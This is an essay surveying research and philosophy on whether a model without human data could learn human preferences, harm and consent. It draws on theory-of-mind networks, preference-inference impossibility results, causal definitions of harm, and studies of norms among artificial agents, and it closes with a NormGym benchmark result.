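In their simplest experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues tested what happens when an observer trained on one kind of agent meets another. These agents had no goals and chose among five actions with fixed probabilities. In one "species", an agent nearly always repeated the same action. In another, agents spread their choices much more evenly. Suppose an observer has seen an agent act once, and the agent moved left. An ideal observer would put the probability that it moves left next time at

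(α + 1) / (5α + 1),

where α describes the species. For the repetitive species α was 0.01, which gives 96 percent. For the more varied one it was 3, which gives 25 percent. The trained networks came close to such ideal estimates for their own species and predicted members of other species less accurately. An observer that had known only repetitive agents would be almost certain that a varied one was about to repeat itself, when the real chance was one in four.

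This kind of mistake fades after enough observations, because the agent's observed behavior outweighs the observer's expectations. Training on varied agents also helps. A ToMnet trained on both species learned to infer which one it was observing.

Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a similar benefit in cooperative games. In one game, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and chooses one of four actions, from which Bob must guess the number. There are 24 ways to match actions to numbers, and each pair that trains together settles on one of them. A single Bob trained with many Alices tended to learn a generic strategy. A system that first inferred which kind of Alice it had met, then chose a specialist Bob to suit her, did better as the variety of partners grew. The same approach worked in Overcooked, a video game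 about running a kitchen, but there the intentions the system could infer came from a list people had written in advance, with entries such as picking up an onion.

The newest successor to ToMnet also relies heavily on labels. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians walking to 24 places. Each pedestrian had preferences among six types of place and beliefs about which places were open. The network stores its estimates of beliefs and desires separately, so the researchers could edit either one. Changing the estimated desires moved the predicted destination to places of the matching type, and marking a place as closed made the network less likely to predict a visit there. This separation is cleaner than ToMnet's, but the network learned it from labels giving each simulated pedestrian's true beliefs and desires.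 The researchers explicitly do not claim that behaviour alone would reveal these beliefs and desires.

Some of what networks learn about minds does extend beyond their training. In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025), a network learned to identify almost perfectly which container an agent believes an object is in. Researchers then tested it on questions it had not been trained on, about what one agent thinks another agent believes. With three containers to choose from, its average accuracy ranged from 56 to 79 percent across settings, compared with 33 percent for guessing. With one more layer of belief, its accuracy ranged from 46 to 69 percent.

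### Wants and mistakes

ToMnet's task was easier because the agents in the experiment on goals always took the best route, so the route revealed the goal. People's behavior reveals their preferences less clearly. Suppose a man sets his alarm for six every night and presses the snooze button until seven every morning. His behavior is equally consistent with wanting to get up at six but lacking the willpower, and with wanting to sleep until seven but liking the feeling of having set an early alarm.

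Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every state. A planner p is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all the person's biases and lapses. A planner and a reward function R fit the person if

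p(R) = π.

An observer who knows the policy π completely and can predict every action still cannot work out the reward function R, because every possible reward function yields π when paired with some planner. For instance, a planner could ignore the reward and produce π regardless.

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits does not reliably rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward, and show that some absurd explanations are among the simplest.

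| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the man |
|---|---|---|
| Produces π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | He wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He wants exactly what he does and never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He hates everything he does and always chooses the worst option |

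The proof is short. Any explanation that fits, including the simplest one, yields π if you run its planner on its reward. A few more lines of code then turn π into any row of the table. So each of these absurd explanations is at most slightly longer than the simplest one.

Even a sensible explanation has an equally simple opposite. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward and then does what p would do. Then

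(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Reversing a sign takes hardly any code, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

They argue, without proving it, that the explanation people would accept is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. One reason is that it must include the size of each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, affect what they will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person may change their mind when someone words the question differently.

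The theorem has limits. As Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. They exclude this by assuming a "reasonable" language, which nobody has managed to define. The theorem also concerns behaviour, not the mechanism behind it. A brain scan might reveal something that looks like a planner, but researchers would still have to decide which signals represented wanting.

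Dennett thought that radically different interpretations of the same person were important in theory but hardly ever a problem in practice. His method excludes the reversed explanation, even though it fits every action perfectly, because he starts by assuming that people are roughly rational and want what they ought to want, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and say that observation alone cannot supply them. They infer that people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Dennett and they can both be right, because the ambiguity is small for an observer who already thinks about people as people do.

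A model trained without human data would get its assumptions from other agents. If those agents planned flawlessly, like the ones in ToMnet's mazes, the model would mistake every human error for a preference. Allowing for random errors would not solve the problem. Suppose a woman wants salad for lunch but, out of habit, eats a burger seven days out of ten. An observer assumes that people choose what they prefer 70 percent of the time and err at random otherwise. If the observer starts at even odds, the odds that she prefers burgers will be 30 to 1 after ten lunches and hundreds of trillions to one after 100.

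More observation corrected the mistake with ToMnet's random agents, but here it makes the mistake worse. The observer predicts her lunches correctly throughout, so training it to predict better would not help. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. Preferences are different once a system acts on them, because the system would have to choose between bringing her a burger and bringing her a salad.

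Recent work has found other gaps between behaviour and preference, some of which remain even if the agent is perfectly rational. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a family of reward functions that all lead to the same behaviour:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s).

Here β is the discount factor, p gives the transition probabilities, and h can be any function of the state. The agent loses h(s) in reward when it leaves state s and gains the discounted value of h at the next state when it arrives there. Over a full sequence of states, these terms cancel except for the one at the start, so the best policy stays the same. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the transition probabilities don't change.

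In other cases, an observer may know what an agent wants without knowing what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe an AI that chooses between two medical treatments and knows exactly how well each works for its current patients. It then meets patients who also take a drug that controls their blood pressure. The AI might expect the first treatment to succeed for 20 percent of these patients and the second for 80 percent, or it might expect 80 percent for the first and 40 percent for the second. Both possibilities fit its past behaviour, so an observer cannot predict which treatment it will choose. But Bellot and colleagues show that behaviour can sometimes rule out certain choices, particularly when the new situation was common in the old data.

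People are also still learning what works for them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how well an observer can infer the goal of an agent that starts out acting badly and improves. They prove guarantees for some methods and show that none is possible in other cases.

### Which parts of preference need humans

A model trained only on simulated physics with no agents would probably not learn the concept of preference, but observing animals or artificial agents would be enough. ToMnet learned from artificial agents to represent an agent's favourite object, to separate that preference from the effort of reaching the object, and to account for false beliefs. The experiments used tiny worlds, but agents in a larger world would have more possible moves, which would make representing an agent's goal even more useful than listing its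 moves.

Learning what humans prefer takes more information. Suppose a model had to rank the 1,854 kinds of object in the THINGS collection by how much one person would like to own them. Specifying one order out of all the possible ones takes about 17,500 bits, so without information about the person's tastes, the model would need answers to at least that many yes-or-no questions. In practice, it could predict some of the answers from information about other animals, which also seek food, warmth and rest. But it would first need concepts for the things people want, and people often want things that exist only in their understanding of the world. AI safety researchers call the resulting difficulty the pointers problem.

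Language gives people preferences that no other animal shows. Dennett imagines a diner who wants a mushroom omelette made with exactly two eggs, along with half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. He doubts that a creature without language could come to want anything so specific. He also points out that putting a wish into words can make it more exact, since people who have said what they want then tend to want precisely that. A model could learn about these preferences only from people who had expressed them, or from records of what they had said.

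Watching people would also teach a model how they tend to depart from their plans, such as how long the man with the alarm stays in bed on a cold morning. It would not show whether staying in bed was his preference or his mistake. He could tell the model which it was, but speaking is also behaviour, and the model would need a reason to give his words more weight than his pressing the snooze button. People usually assume, without noticing, that he is much like themselves, and this gives them a reason. A model that had learned about agents from pigeons or mazes would need its builders to supply one.

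## Harm: what a causal model supplies and what it lacks

Philosophers most often define harm using the *counterfactual comparative account*, on which an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. A driver who breaks a cyclist's leg harms the cyclist because she would otherwise have been better off, with an unbroken leg. A model that had learned only physics might correctly answer the causal question of what would have happened to the leg, but whether an unbroken leg is better for the cyclist is a question about value. Two groups of researchers wrote formal definitions of harm in 2022 that make it fairly easy to separate these questions.

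### Two treatments with the same survival rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 percent, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both treatments have an 80 percent survival rate, so a trial that counted only survivors could not distinguish them. According to the paper, doctors nevertheless consistently prefer Treatment 1. Unlike Treatment 1, Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived without treatment.

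To calculate how often, they use a structural causal model, which is a set of equations giving each outcome in terms of its causes. Each patient has three hidden traits, which occur independently. Half of patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40 percent resist Treatment 1, and 20 percent are allergic to Treatment 2. The equations amount to three rules:

- Untreated patients live if they are robust.
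- Patients on Treatment 1 live if they are robust or do not resist it.
- Patients on Treatment 2 live if they are not allergic to it.

To work out what would otherwise have happened to a patient, we keep her traits fixed and change the treatment. The definition also needs a default action ā to compare with, and a utility function U, which gives a number for how good each outcome is for her. When utility depends only on the outcome, the expected harm of an action a is

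E[h | a] = Σ P(e) · max{0, U(Y_ā(e)) − U(Y_a(e))}.

The sum runs over every combination of traits e, and Y_a(e) is the outcome of action a for a patient with those traits. Taking the maximum with zero stops one patient's gain from cancelling another's loss.

Let living have utility 1 and dying 0, and let the default be no treatment. Treatment 2 then harms the 10 percent of patients (0.5 × 0.2) who are both robust and allergic. Swapping the two utilities inside the formula gives the expected benefit.

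| | Survive | Live, but would have died untreated (benefit) | Die, but would have lived untreated (harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

Both treatments raise survival from 50 to 80 percent, so benefit minus harm is 30 percentage points for each. Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. A system that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the treatments, and would prefer Treatment 1 only if it gave extra weight to harm. Giving harm extra weight can sacrifice very little benefit. In their model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 percent and the drug's effect by only 2 percent.

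The 10 percent figure assumes that robustness and allergy occur independently. If every allergic patient were robust, Treatment 2 would harm 20 percent of patients, and if none were, it would harm nobody. The survival rates would be the same in all three cases, so an observer also needs to know how the treatment works. A model trained on simulated physics may have an advantage here, because it learns how outcomes come about and can rerun an accident with one thing changed. It would still need evidence about bodies, but much of that could come from other mammals.

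Human ratings of outcomes cannot replace this causal knowledge. If raters penalise deaths after Treatment 2 more heavily than deaths after Treatment 1, their ratings work until conditions change and Treatment 1 becomes the one that kills robust patients. Richens and colleagues prove that this problem applies to any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, provided the outcome matters to the person at all, and not just the choice of action. The link between actions and outcomes could change so that maximising the objective leads to needless harm, even if the system retrains.

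### The same causes with different values

Changing the utilities while keeping the equations can swap all the harms and benefits in the table, even though the same patients live and die. If the patients also had a painful, incurable illness and would all rather die than live with it, dying would have utility 1 and living 0. Treatment 1 would then harm 30 percent of them by keeping them alive, while Treatment 2 would harm 40 percent and benefit 10 percent.

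Smaller differences in value can also change the verdict. Suppose Treatment 1 blinds every patient who does not resist it, and living blind has utility 1 − w. Thirty percent of patients are robust and do not resist the treatment, so they would have lived anyway and lose only their sight. Treatment 1's expected harm is 0.3w, which exceeds Treatment 2's 0.1 if w is more than a third. For a given patient, w is more than a third if she would rather take a one-in-three risk of death than go blind. People differ about this, and anatomy doesn't determine who is right.

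The choice of default matters as much as the utilities. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility d instead of a default action. On their definition, an act harms a person if the outcome has a utility below d and the act, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. Their companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), measures the harm as

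max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)},

where u is the utility function, o is the actual outcome and o′ is the better one. If several alternatives qualify, the largest result counts.

With recovery as the default, Treatment 1 now harms 16 percent of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20 percent. Treatment 1 fails to save 20 percent of patients, and four in five of those (16 percent of all patients) would have survived on Treatment 2. Treatment 2 kills 20 percent, and Beckers and his co-authors count all these deaths as harm, even those of patients the disease would have killed anyway.

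Each group thinks the other's figures are misleading. Beckers and colleagues point out that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treated nobody would harm nobody. Richens and colleagues answer that doctors usually measure a medicine's harms against going untreated, and that a patient who would have done better on another drug has benefited less but has not been harmed. They regard the default as part of the question. If guidelines require a doctor to give Treatment 1 and she does nothing, the default is Treatment 1, and she harms the 30 percent of patients it would have saved. For a passer-by with no duty of care, the default is doing nothing, so he harms no one by not acting. The doctor and the passer-by behave identically and the same patients die, so the difference in harm must come from what people expect of doctors.

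Beckers and colleagues give a plainer example, in which a customer leaves a restaurant without tipping. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, we would naturally say that the customer harmed the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the customer merely failed to benefit the waiter. The causes are the same in both places, and the utilities can be too. Only the default differs, and they say they have no general recipe for choosing it.

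The default seems to combine what people normally do with what they owe one another, and physics contains no information about what they owe. A model could learn from observation what usually happens and use that as the default. This works for tips, but it fails in a town where thieves rob every traveller, because robbery is usual there and still harms the travellers.

Sometimes the equations, the utilities and the default do not determine whether an action was harmful. Richens and colleagues describe a thief, Alice, who steals one dollar from Bob just before a better thief, Eve, would have stolen two. In another case, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Most people would probably say that Alice harmed Bob in the first case but not in the second, although the same equations describe both. To match these judgements, Richens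 and colleagues count only the direct effect of the theft but the whole effect of the shot, including the torture it prevents. People choose which effects to count by thinking about why Alice acted and what matters morally.

The philosopher Alastair Norcross would avoid the problem of defaults by giving up unqualified claims that an act harms someone. As Eggleston explains in *Some Acts Really Harm*, Norcross thinks we can say only that an act is worse for a person than one alternative and better than another. Eggleston rejects this view and defends the standard account. A machine that had the person's utilities could make Norcross's comparisons without a default, but on his view a rule against causing harm would be incomplete until somebody specified the alternative to compare the act with.

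A model trained without human data could therefore learn much of the causal part of harm. Animals also avoid injury and seek food, so observing them could give the model a rough estimate of some human utilities, but not of how much a particular person values her sight. The model would have nothing from which to learn the defaults that depend on human duties and customs.

### Damage as a substitute for harm

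Such a model might still have a concept close to harm. A living body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits, and repairs itself after a cut. We can call an event *damage* if it leaves a self-maintaining system less able to keep itself going than it would otherwise have been. This definition is the comparative account with utility replaced by the body's capacity to maintain itself. Recordings of wild animals would contain many examples of damage, but simulated physics would contain none.

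The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has proposed a definition of harm that overlaps with damage. Richens and colleagues quote her as saying that one harms someone by causing "pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death". Most of the bodily items on her list are usually damage, but discomfort often is not, so how well damage can substitute for harm depends on the case.

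An hour after a surgeon removes an inflamed appendix, the patient is weaker than he would have been without the operation, but a month later he is alive when he might well have been dead. Damage is a good measure of harm here if we track it over a long enough period. It is a much worse measure for a vasectomy, which hardly affects the body's ability to maintain itself. If a surgeon sterilised a man without asking him, the man would suffer a grave harm but very little damage.

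Vaccination is an easier case. It causes a sore arm and perhaps a day of fever, followed by years of better resistance to a disease. It is not damaging overall, because damage concerns what the body is able to do. If damage concerned only what happened to the body, most vaccinations against rare diseases would count as slightly damaging, since most people would never have caught the disease.

A tattoo is a shallow wound that heals in a few weeks. The wound is much the same for a sailor who chose an anchor and for a prisoner whose guards held him down and marked him with a number. Seana Shiffrin's account of harm separates the two. She holds, as Rabenberg reports in *Harm*, that a harm is a condition that clashes severely with a person's will. A model could apply her account only if it represented what the sailor and the prisoner wanted. (Permission may also matter in its own right, as a defence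 to the charge of harm.)

The concept of damage works best for painless death, which is the complete and permanent failure of a self-maintaining system. A concept based on suffering would miss it. But people disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending her life. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default, and the concept of damage leaves no room for it. The concept also applies equally to the death of a weed or a tumour. A surgeon who removes a tumour destroys one self-maintaining system to preserve another, and a model would need some further basis for giving weight to the patient and not the tumour.

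Humiliation involves almost no physical damage. If a manager reads an employee's private letter aloud to the whole office, the employee's pulse and stress hormones rise, but they would also rise if he ran for a bus. Theft can leave the body unaffected too. Richens and colleagues mention someone who wins the lottery and then loses half the money to a thief. The theft harms her, even though having half the winnings is not a bad state.

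Damage covers much of the harm that people share with other animals, but misses most of the harm that depends on their wishes and their standing with one another. A machine that only avoided damage would not poison anyone, but it might sterilise or rob people if that served its goal. If its goal were to prevent damage, it might stop people from climbing mountains.

### Could an outsider follow the pattern?

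An engineer might try to repair the concept of damage by adding a condition for each case it gets wrong. In 1981, the philosopher John McDowell gave a reason to doubt that this process would ever finish. He was writing about value concepts in general, including thick concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "kind", "selfish" and "cruel" as examples of thick concepts, and contrasts them with thin ones such as "right" and "bad".

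McDowell accepts that two acts cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some non-evaluative fact. But he argues that acts of one evaluative kind need not share anything that can be stated in non-evaluative terms. Philosophers call this idea *shapelessness*. Margaret Little, whom Väyrynen quotes in *Shapelessness in Context*, gives the example that it can be cruel to kick a dog, tease someone who is easily hurt or leave a friend off a guest list, but a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not being cruel. An outsider who had a long list of cruel acts described in neutral language, but did not understand why insiders grouped them, might be unable to extend the list to new cases.

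In terms of description length, the question is whether any description of the cruel acts is much shorter than a list of them. That value depends on ordinary facts guarantees only that such a list exists. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) reports that both sides in the debate over moral principles generally agree that such lists are not principles, because they contain irrelevant details and explain nothing. If value concepts were completely shapeless, an outsider would be in the same position with cruel acts as with the stones the collector picked up on the beach.

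Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to this kind of view in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They start from the fact that people's moral judgements change with descriptive information. We hear that someone broke a promise and think he acted wrongly. Then we learn that he broke it to save a life, and change our minds. If we later learn that many more people died as a result, we go back to thinking he acted wrongly.

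Their main objection to shapelessness, according to Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2012), is that it conflicts with the platitude that a word applies to things because of how those things are. They also have an argument about learning, which bears more directly on what a model could be taught. People have finite minds and meet a finite number of examples, yet they apply words like "cruel" to new cases. The best explanation is that the examples share a pattern that people have picked up. The pattern may be disjunctive. Suppose one pair of games shares feature F₁, another pair F₂ and a third pair F₃. No single feature unites them, but every game has F₁ or F₂ or F₃. The pattern may also be too complicated for anyone to put into words.

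Tsu is not persuaded, and cites Garfield's objection that a pattern has to be short and clear for creatures with our limited minds to learn it, and that nobody has produced such a pattern even for "game". This objection is weaker now that image-recognition networks learn to identify horses in new photographs using patterns nobody has managed to write down. A learner can evidently pick up a pattern that it cannot state.

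Väyrynen also weakens McDowell's argument. He points out that "painful" and even "horse" are notoriously hard to define without using the words themselves, so the difficulty is not special to values. He distinguishes the modest claim that the meaning of "cruel" contains no neutral rule for applying it from the strong claim that no neutral pattern unites cruel acts, whether or not the pattern is part of the word's meaning. The examples mostly support the modest claim, but only the strong one would prevent an outsider from learning to apply the word.

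The argument from learning also has a gap, because the finite learners it describes are human. A child who learns the word "cruel" has been hurt by teasing, and she may extend the word to new cases partly by imagining how they would feel. The pattern she learns may have a short description only for a mind that reacts as hers does. Those reactions are physical facts, so the pattern still has a neutral description, but that description might have to include much of human psychology.

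If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, a model that has learned only physics would learn the concept of harm from enough labelled examples. If the pattern takes 100,000 bits to describe to such a model, about 7 million examples would be enough under the learning bound from the first section, with both error settings at 1 percent. That guarantee covers only new cases from the same source as the examples. A model that learned from injuries and thefts could do well on other injuries and thefts and still fail on humiliation. If the strong version of shapelessness is true, such failures would continue however many examples the model received, unless it came to understand the human concerns behind the examples.

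To help decide between these views, researchers could train a model without human data, teach it to recognize harm in several kinds of case, and test it on a kind they had left out. Today's language models would be poor subjects for this test because they learned from human writing.

Harm should be easier to teach than cruelty, because the causal model already supplies part of the concept. The examples would need to supply only the utilities and the defaults. A patient can say how much she values her sight, but the defaults look harder to specify. It is hard to describe what a doctor's duty, an American waiter's tip and a traveller's right to keep his purse have in common without mentioning what people owe one another.

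For a model that receives no examples, the dispute makes almost no difference. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, the pattern of harm exists among the facts the model could represent, but so do countless other patterns, and nothing would lead it to single out this one. If McDowell is right, there may be no such pattern among those facts. In both cases, the model could predict exactly which patients would die under each treatment, but nothing would lead it to distinguish the deaths of patients who would otherwise have lived from other deaths.

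## Consent: a concept that rests on social practice

On two Saturdays, a woman takes her neighbour's bicycle from his porch, rides it to the market and returns it undamaged. He has no use for it on either day. He gave her permission for the first ride, but she didn't ask before the second. The second ride leaves him no worse off than if she had walked, so it causes no harm under a definition that compares how well off he is in each case, but she has still wronged him. Singh (2022) points out in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* that consent is the difference between borrowing and stealing.

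The bicycle rolls the same way whether or not he said yes, so a model that had learned only physics would have no reason to connect his words with the ride.

### A power over what others may do

A woman owes her neighbour a duty not to take his bicycle, and his consent releases her from it. His brother cannot release her, because she owes the duty to the neighbour in particular. Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, gives the example of a hairdresser, who would wrong you by cutting your hair if you had not agreed.

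The section on preference used T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Let w(a) be 1 if the woman may take action a, and 0 if she may not. When her neighbour says "sure",

w(ride) changes from 0 to 1, and T(s′ | s, ride) stays the same.

Other acts can change w too. When a passenger steps out of a full lift, someone waiting is then allowed to step in, but the passenger hasn't consented to anything and may not have noticed that anyone was there. Normally, people consent by doing something they expect others to take as giving permission. A model of consent therefore has to represent what one agent means another to understand, which is harder than learning which events come before which permissions.

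Philosophers disagree about whether consent is the choice in a person's mind or the act of communicating it. According to Singh, it is hard to see how a private thought could change what somebody else may do, but if communication is enough, it is hard to explain mistakes, such as the neighbour saying "sure" because he thought she wanted his wheelbarrow. The legal theorist Larry Alexander, whom Singh cites, holds that whether she does wrong depends on what the neighbour really agreed to, while whether she is to blame depends on what she believed he had agreed to.

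### Competence, information and pressure

Saying yes isn't always enough for valid consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, writers on medical ethics since the 1970s have mostly counted consent as valid if the patient is sufficiently competent, informed and free from pressure. Each condition depends on different facts about people.

To apply the competence condition, a model would need to know how human minds mature and how fever, alcohol and dementia affect them. But biology does not settle the threshold for competence. Children's judgement improves gradually, while the law usually sets a fixed age, which varies between countries.

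Applying the information condition requires knowing what people already know and what matters to them. A surgeon has to mention a small risk of losing the voice, and perhaps explain it at length to a singer, but needn't mention the brand of the scalpel. What doctors must disclose also depends on social practice. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, recount that the ancient Hippocratic tradition advised doctors to hide most things from their patients. Doctors came to accept a duty to inform mainly in the twentieth century, through a change in practice rather than in human bodies.

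Even freedom from pressure, which seems the easiest condition for a model without human data, depends on more than incentives. A model that represents an agent's preferences could calculate how much worse a threat makes refusing, but Dougherty shows that this is not enough to tell whether consent is valid. In one of his cases, a man tells the owner of a struggling nightclub that unless she lets him into the VIP area, he will stop coming and the club will lose $1,000. In another, he threatens to spread false rumours that will cost the club $1,000. She lets him in both times. Dougherty holds that her consent is valid in the first case and invalid in the second, although the pressure on her is equal. The difference is that customers are free to take their business elsewhere but not to slander people.

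The intentions of the person making the threat don't explain such cases either. Dougherty imagines a man who knows he will lose control and smash a woman's glasses unless she lets him pinch her, and who warns her out of concern for her. Her consent to the pinch is still invalid. He proposes that consent is normally invalid when a person gives it because of a penalty for refusing and can legitimately complain about how that penalty affected her choice. He makes an exception for some threats by third parties. If a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot, she can validly ask the bystander to smash the teapot, because that is what she wants him to do in the circumstances.

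A model therefore cannot apply the third condition until it knows which complaints are legitimate, and that depends on what people owe one another. To tell whether one permission has changed, it must already know many others. *Consent* (Simmons, 1998) describes a further limit that also requires this knowledge. Most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave, even if someone made it freely and knowingly.

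### What counts as a yes

The philosopher John Searle gave an influential account of how physical things acquire powers of this kind. He imagines a tribe that builds a wall around its territory. At first the wall keeps outsiders out because it is too high to climb. Over the years it crumbles to a line of stones that anyone could step over, but the tribe and its neighbours still treat the line as a boundary that outsiders may not cross. The stones now have a status that lasts only as long as people collectively accept it. Searle's general formula is "X counts as Y in context C", and he holds that the status Y typically carries rights, duties and permissions.

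What counts as consent depends on social practice. A raised hand counts as a bid at an auction and as a request to speak in a classroom. A nod means yes in most of Europe but traditionally means no in Bulgaria. No physical measurement of the gesture could reveal what it counts as, just as no measurement of a banknote could reveal that it is money.

Collective acceptance does not seem to be enough for consent, though. Until 1991, English law treated a woman's marriage vows as standing consent to sex with her husband. Under Searle's formula, the vows counted as consent in that legal system. Most people today would say that the law was wrong and the wives had not consented. Singh reports a similar objection by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin to John Locke's view that people consent to a government merely by living under it. Pitkin argued that this view makes consent empty, since those who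 refuse end up in the same position as those who agree. Conventions can settle which signal means yes without guaranteeing that the permission is valid.

Consent thus has three parts: a signal, a change in what someone may do, and conditions under which the change is valid. A society of artificial agents might develop some of these without the others. Signals appear to be the easy part, since the networks in the colour-naming games gave meanings to arbitrary words with no human showing them how. But a signal can lift a prohibition only if one already exists, so it matters whether artificial agents can develop norms at all.

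### Norms among artificial agents

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, placed groups of eight learning agents in a grid where berries of 24 colours grew. Each berry was worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, and then reduced the value of every later berry to 1 point. Agents could fire a punishing beam, which took 20 points from the agent that fired it and 35 from the target.

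In one version, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it changed colour, which the other agents could see but it could not. Any agent that then hit the marked agent with the beam received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Groups with the taboo learned first to punish accurately and then to leave the berry alone, while groups without it never learned to avoid the poison.

A third version added a "silly rule", a taboo on one harmless berry. The groups with both taboos ended up eating fewer forbidden berries than the groups with one, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden. They also earned more in the middle stages of training and, unlike some of the other groups, did not fall back into punishing at random. The extra rule apparently gave agents more practice at enforcement. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial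 agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) conclude that pointless rules can help a group learn to enforce and follow norms.

These agents learned to follow and enforce norms but did not create any. The researchers wrote the taboos into the environment and rewarded agents for punishing offenders, and they acknowledge that they did not show norms themselves emerging.

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) does not specify in advance which norms the agents should learn. In one of its games, agents could replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and each colour grew faster the more of it there was, so everyone gained if the group settled on one colour. But half the agents got double reward from red berries and half from green, so they disagreed about which colour to choose. Every agent could see who had punished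 whom, and trained a classifier to predict what the group would punish. An agent received a bonus for punishing behaviour that its classifier predicted the group would disapprove of, and a penalty for punishing anything else.

With this motive, chance patterns in early punishment grew into stable norms. Groups usually came to plant mostly one colour and earned more than groups of ordinary learners. Sometimes they settled on blue, which no agent preferred. This resembles Searle's account quite closely, because planting red was an offence only if the group had come to treat it as one. But Vinitsky and colleagues built in the motive to punish as the group does. They also gave each agent a colour showing what it had last planted, which made offenders easy to recognise. And they had to freeze the classifiers partway through training, because otherwise the groups' gains faded. One possible reason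 is that once agents stop committing an offence, the classifiers get no more examples of it and stop classifying it as an offence.

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) simulated agents that learned rules without punishment. The agents shared apple orchards and a river that needed cleaning, and assumed from the start that everyone might be following a shared set of rules. Each agent initially gave each of 68 candidate rules a 5 percent chance of being in force. It raised that probability when the rule made others' behaviour easier to explain, and accepted the rule at 95 percent, which required evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 361. After 300 steps, a newcomer watching three experienced agents that followed five rules had accepted 83 percent of those rules.

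The newcomer had also accepted many other rules, and only about a third of the rules it believed in were real. For example, agents concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55 percent dirty. The river never got that dirty because others kept cleaning it, so agents never saw anyone move under that condition and mistook this for a prohibition.

Three agents that started with no established rules still converged on some. One was to keep out of land that was "not your property", which seems to have emerged in 4 of the 13 runs. (The paper prints 0.31 percent, but 4/13 is 0.31.) The designers had already supplied the concept of property, and with it something to give consent about, by colouring part of the map as each agent's territory and including "not your property" among the terms from which they generated the candidate rules. The agents chose from 68 of these rules,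 ten of which mention property. None of the 68 allowed an owner to let a visitor in.

### NormGym

The most thorough test of whether a newcomer can discover a community's norms is a benchmark that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *NormGym*. It keeps permission strictly apart from physical possibility. An agent can always carry out a forbidden move, and only afterwards does a red X appear on it for one step, where everyone can see it. Formally, each hidden norm n determines a function w that equals 1 for permitted moves and 0 for forbidden ones, much like the w for the bicycle. The newcomer's reward at each step is

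R = R_task − λ(1 − w),

where R_task is what it earns from its own errands and λ is the penalty for a violation. Completing each of its two errands earns 10 points, and λ is 20, so one violation cancels both.

The 50 norms are arbitrary so that a language model cannot rely on manners learned from its training text. Twelve concern access, such as which door agents may leave by. Eleven concern procedure, such as moving only on even-numbered turns. Sixteen prescribe the shape of a queue, which may have to zigzag away from the counter. The other eleven allocate shared things, for example by giving each of three colour groups its own seats.

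A newcomer spends 200 steps in a café with other agents, at least one of which occasionally breaks the norm. It then must complete its two errands in three new episodes in the café and three in a place it has not seen, such as a bank or a library. Li and colleagues designed these episodes so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. "Joint success" means finishing both errands without breaking the norm.

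| Newcomer | Joint success, café | Joint success, new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
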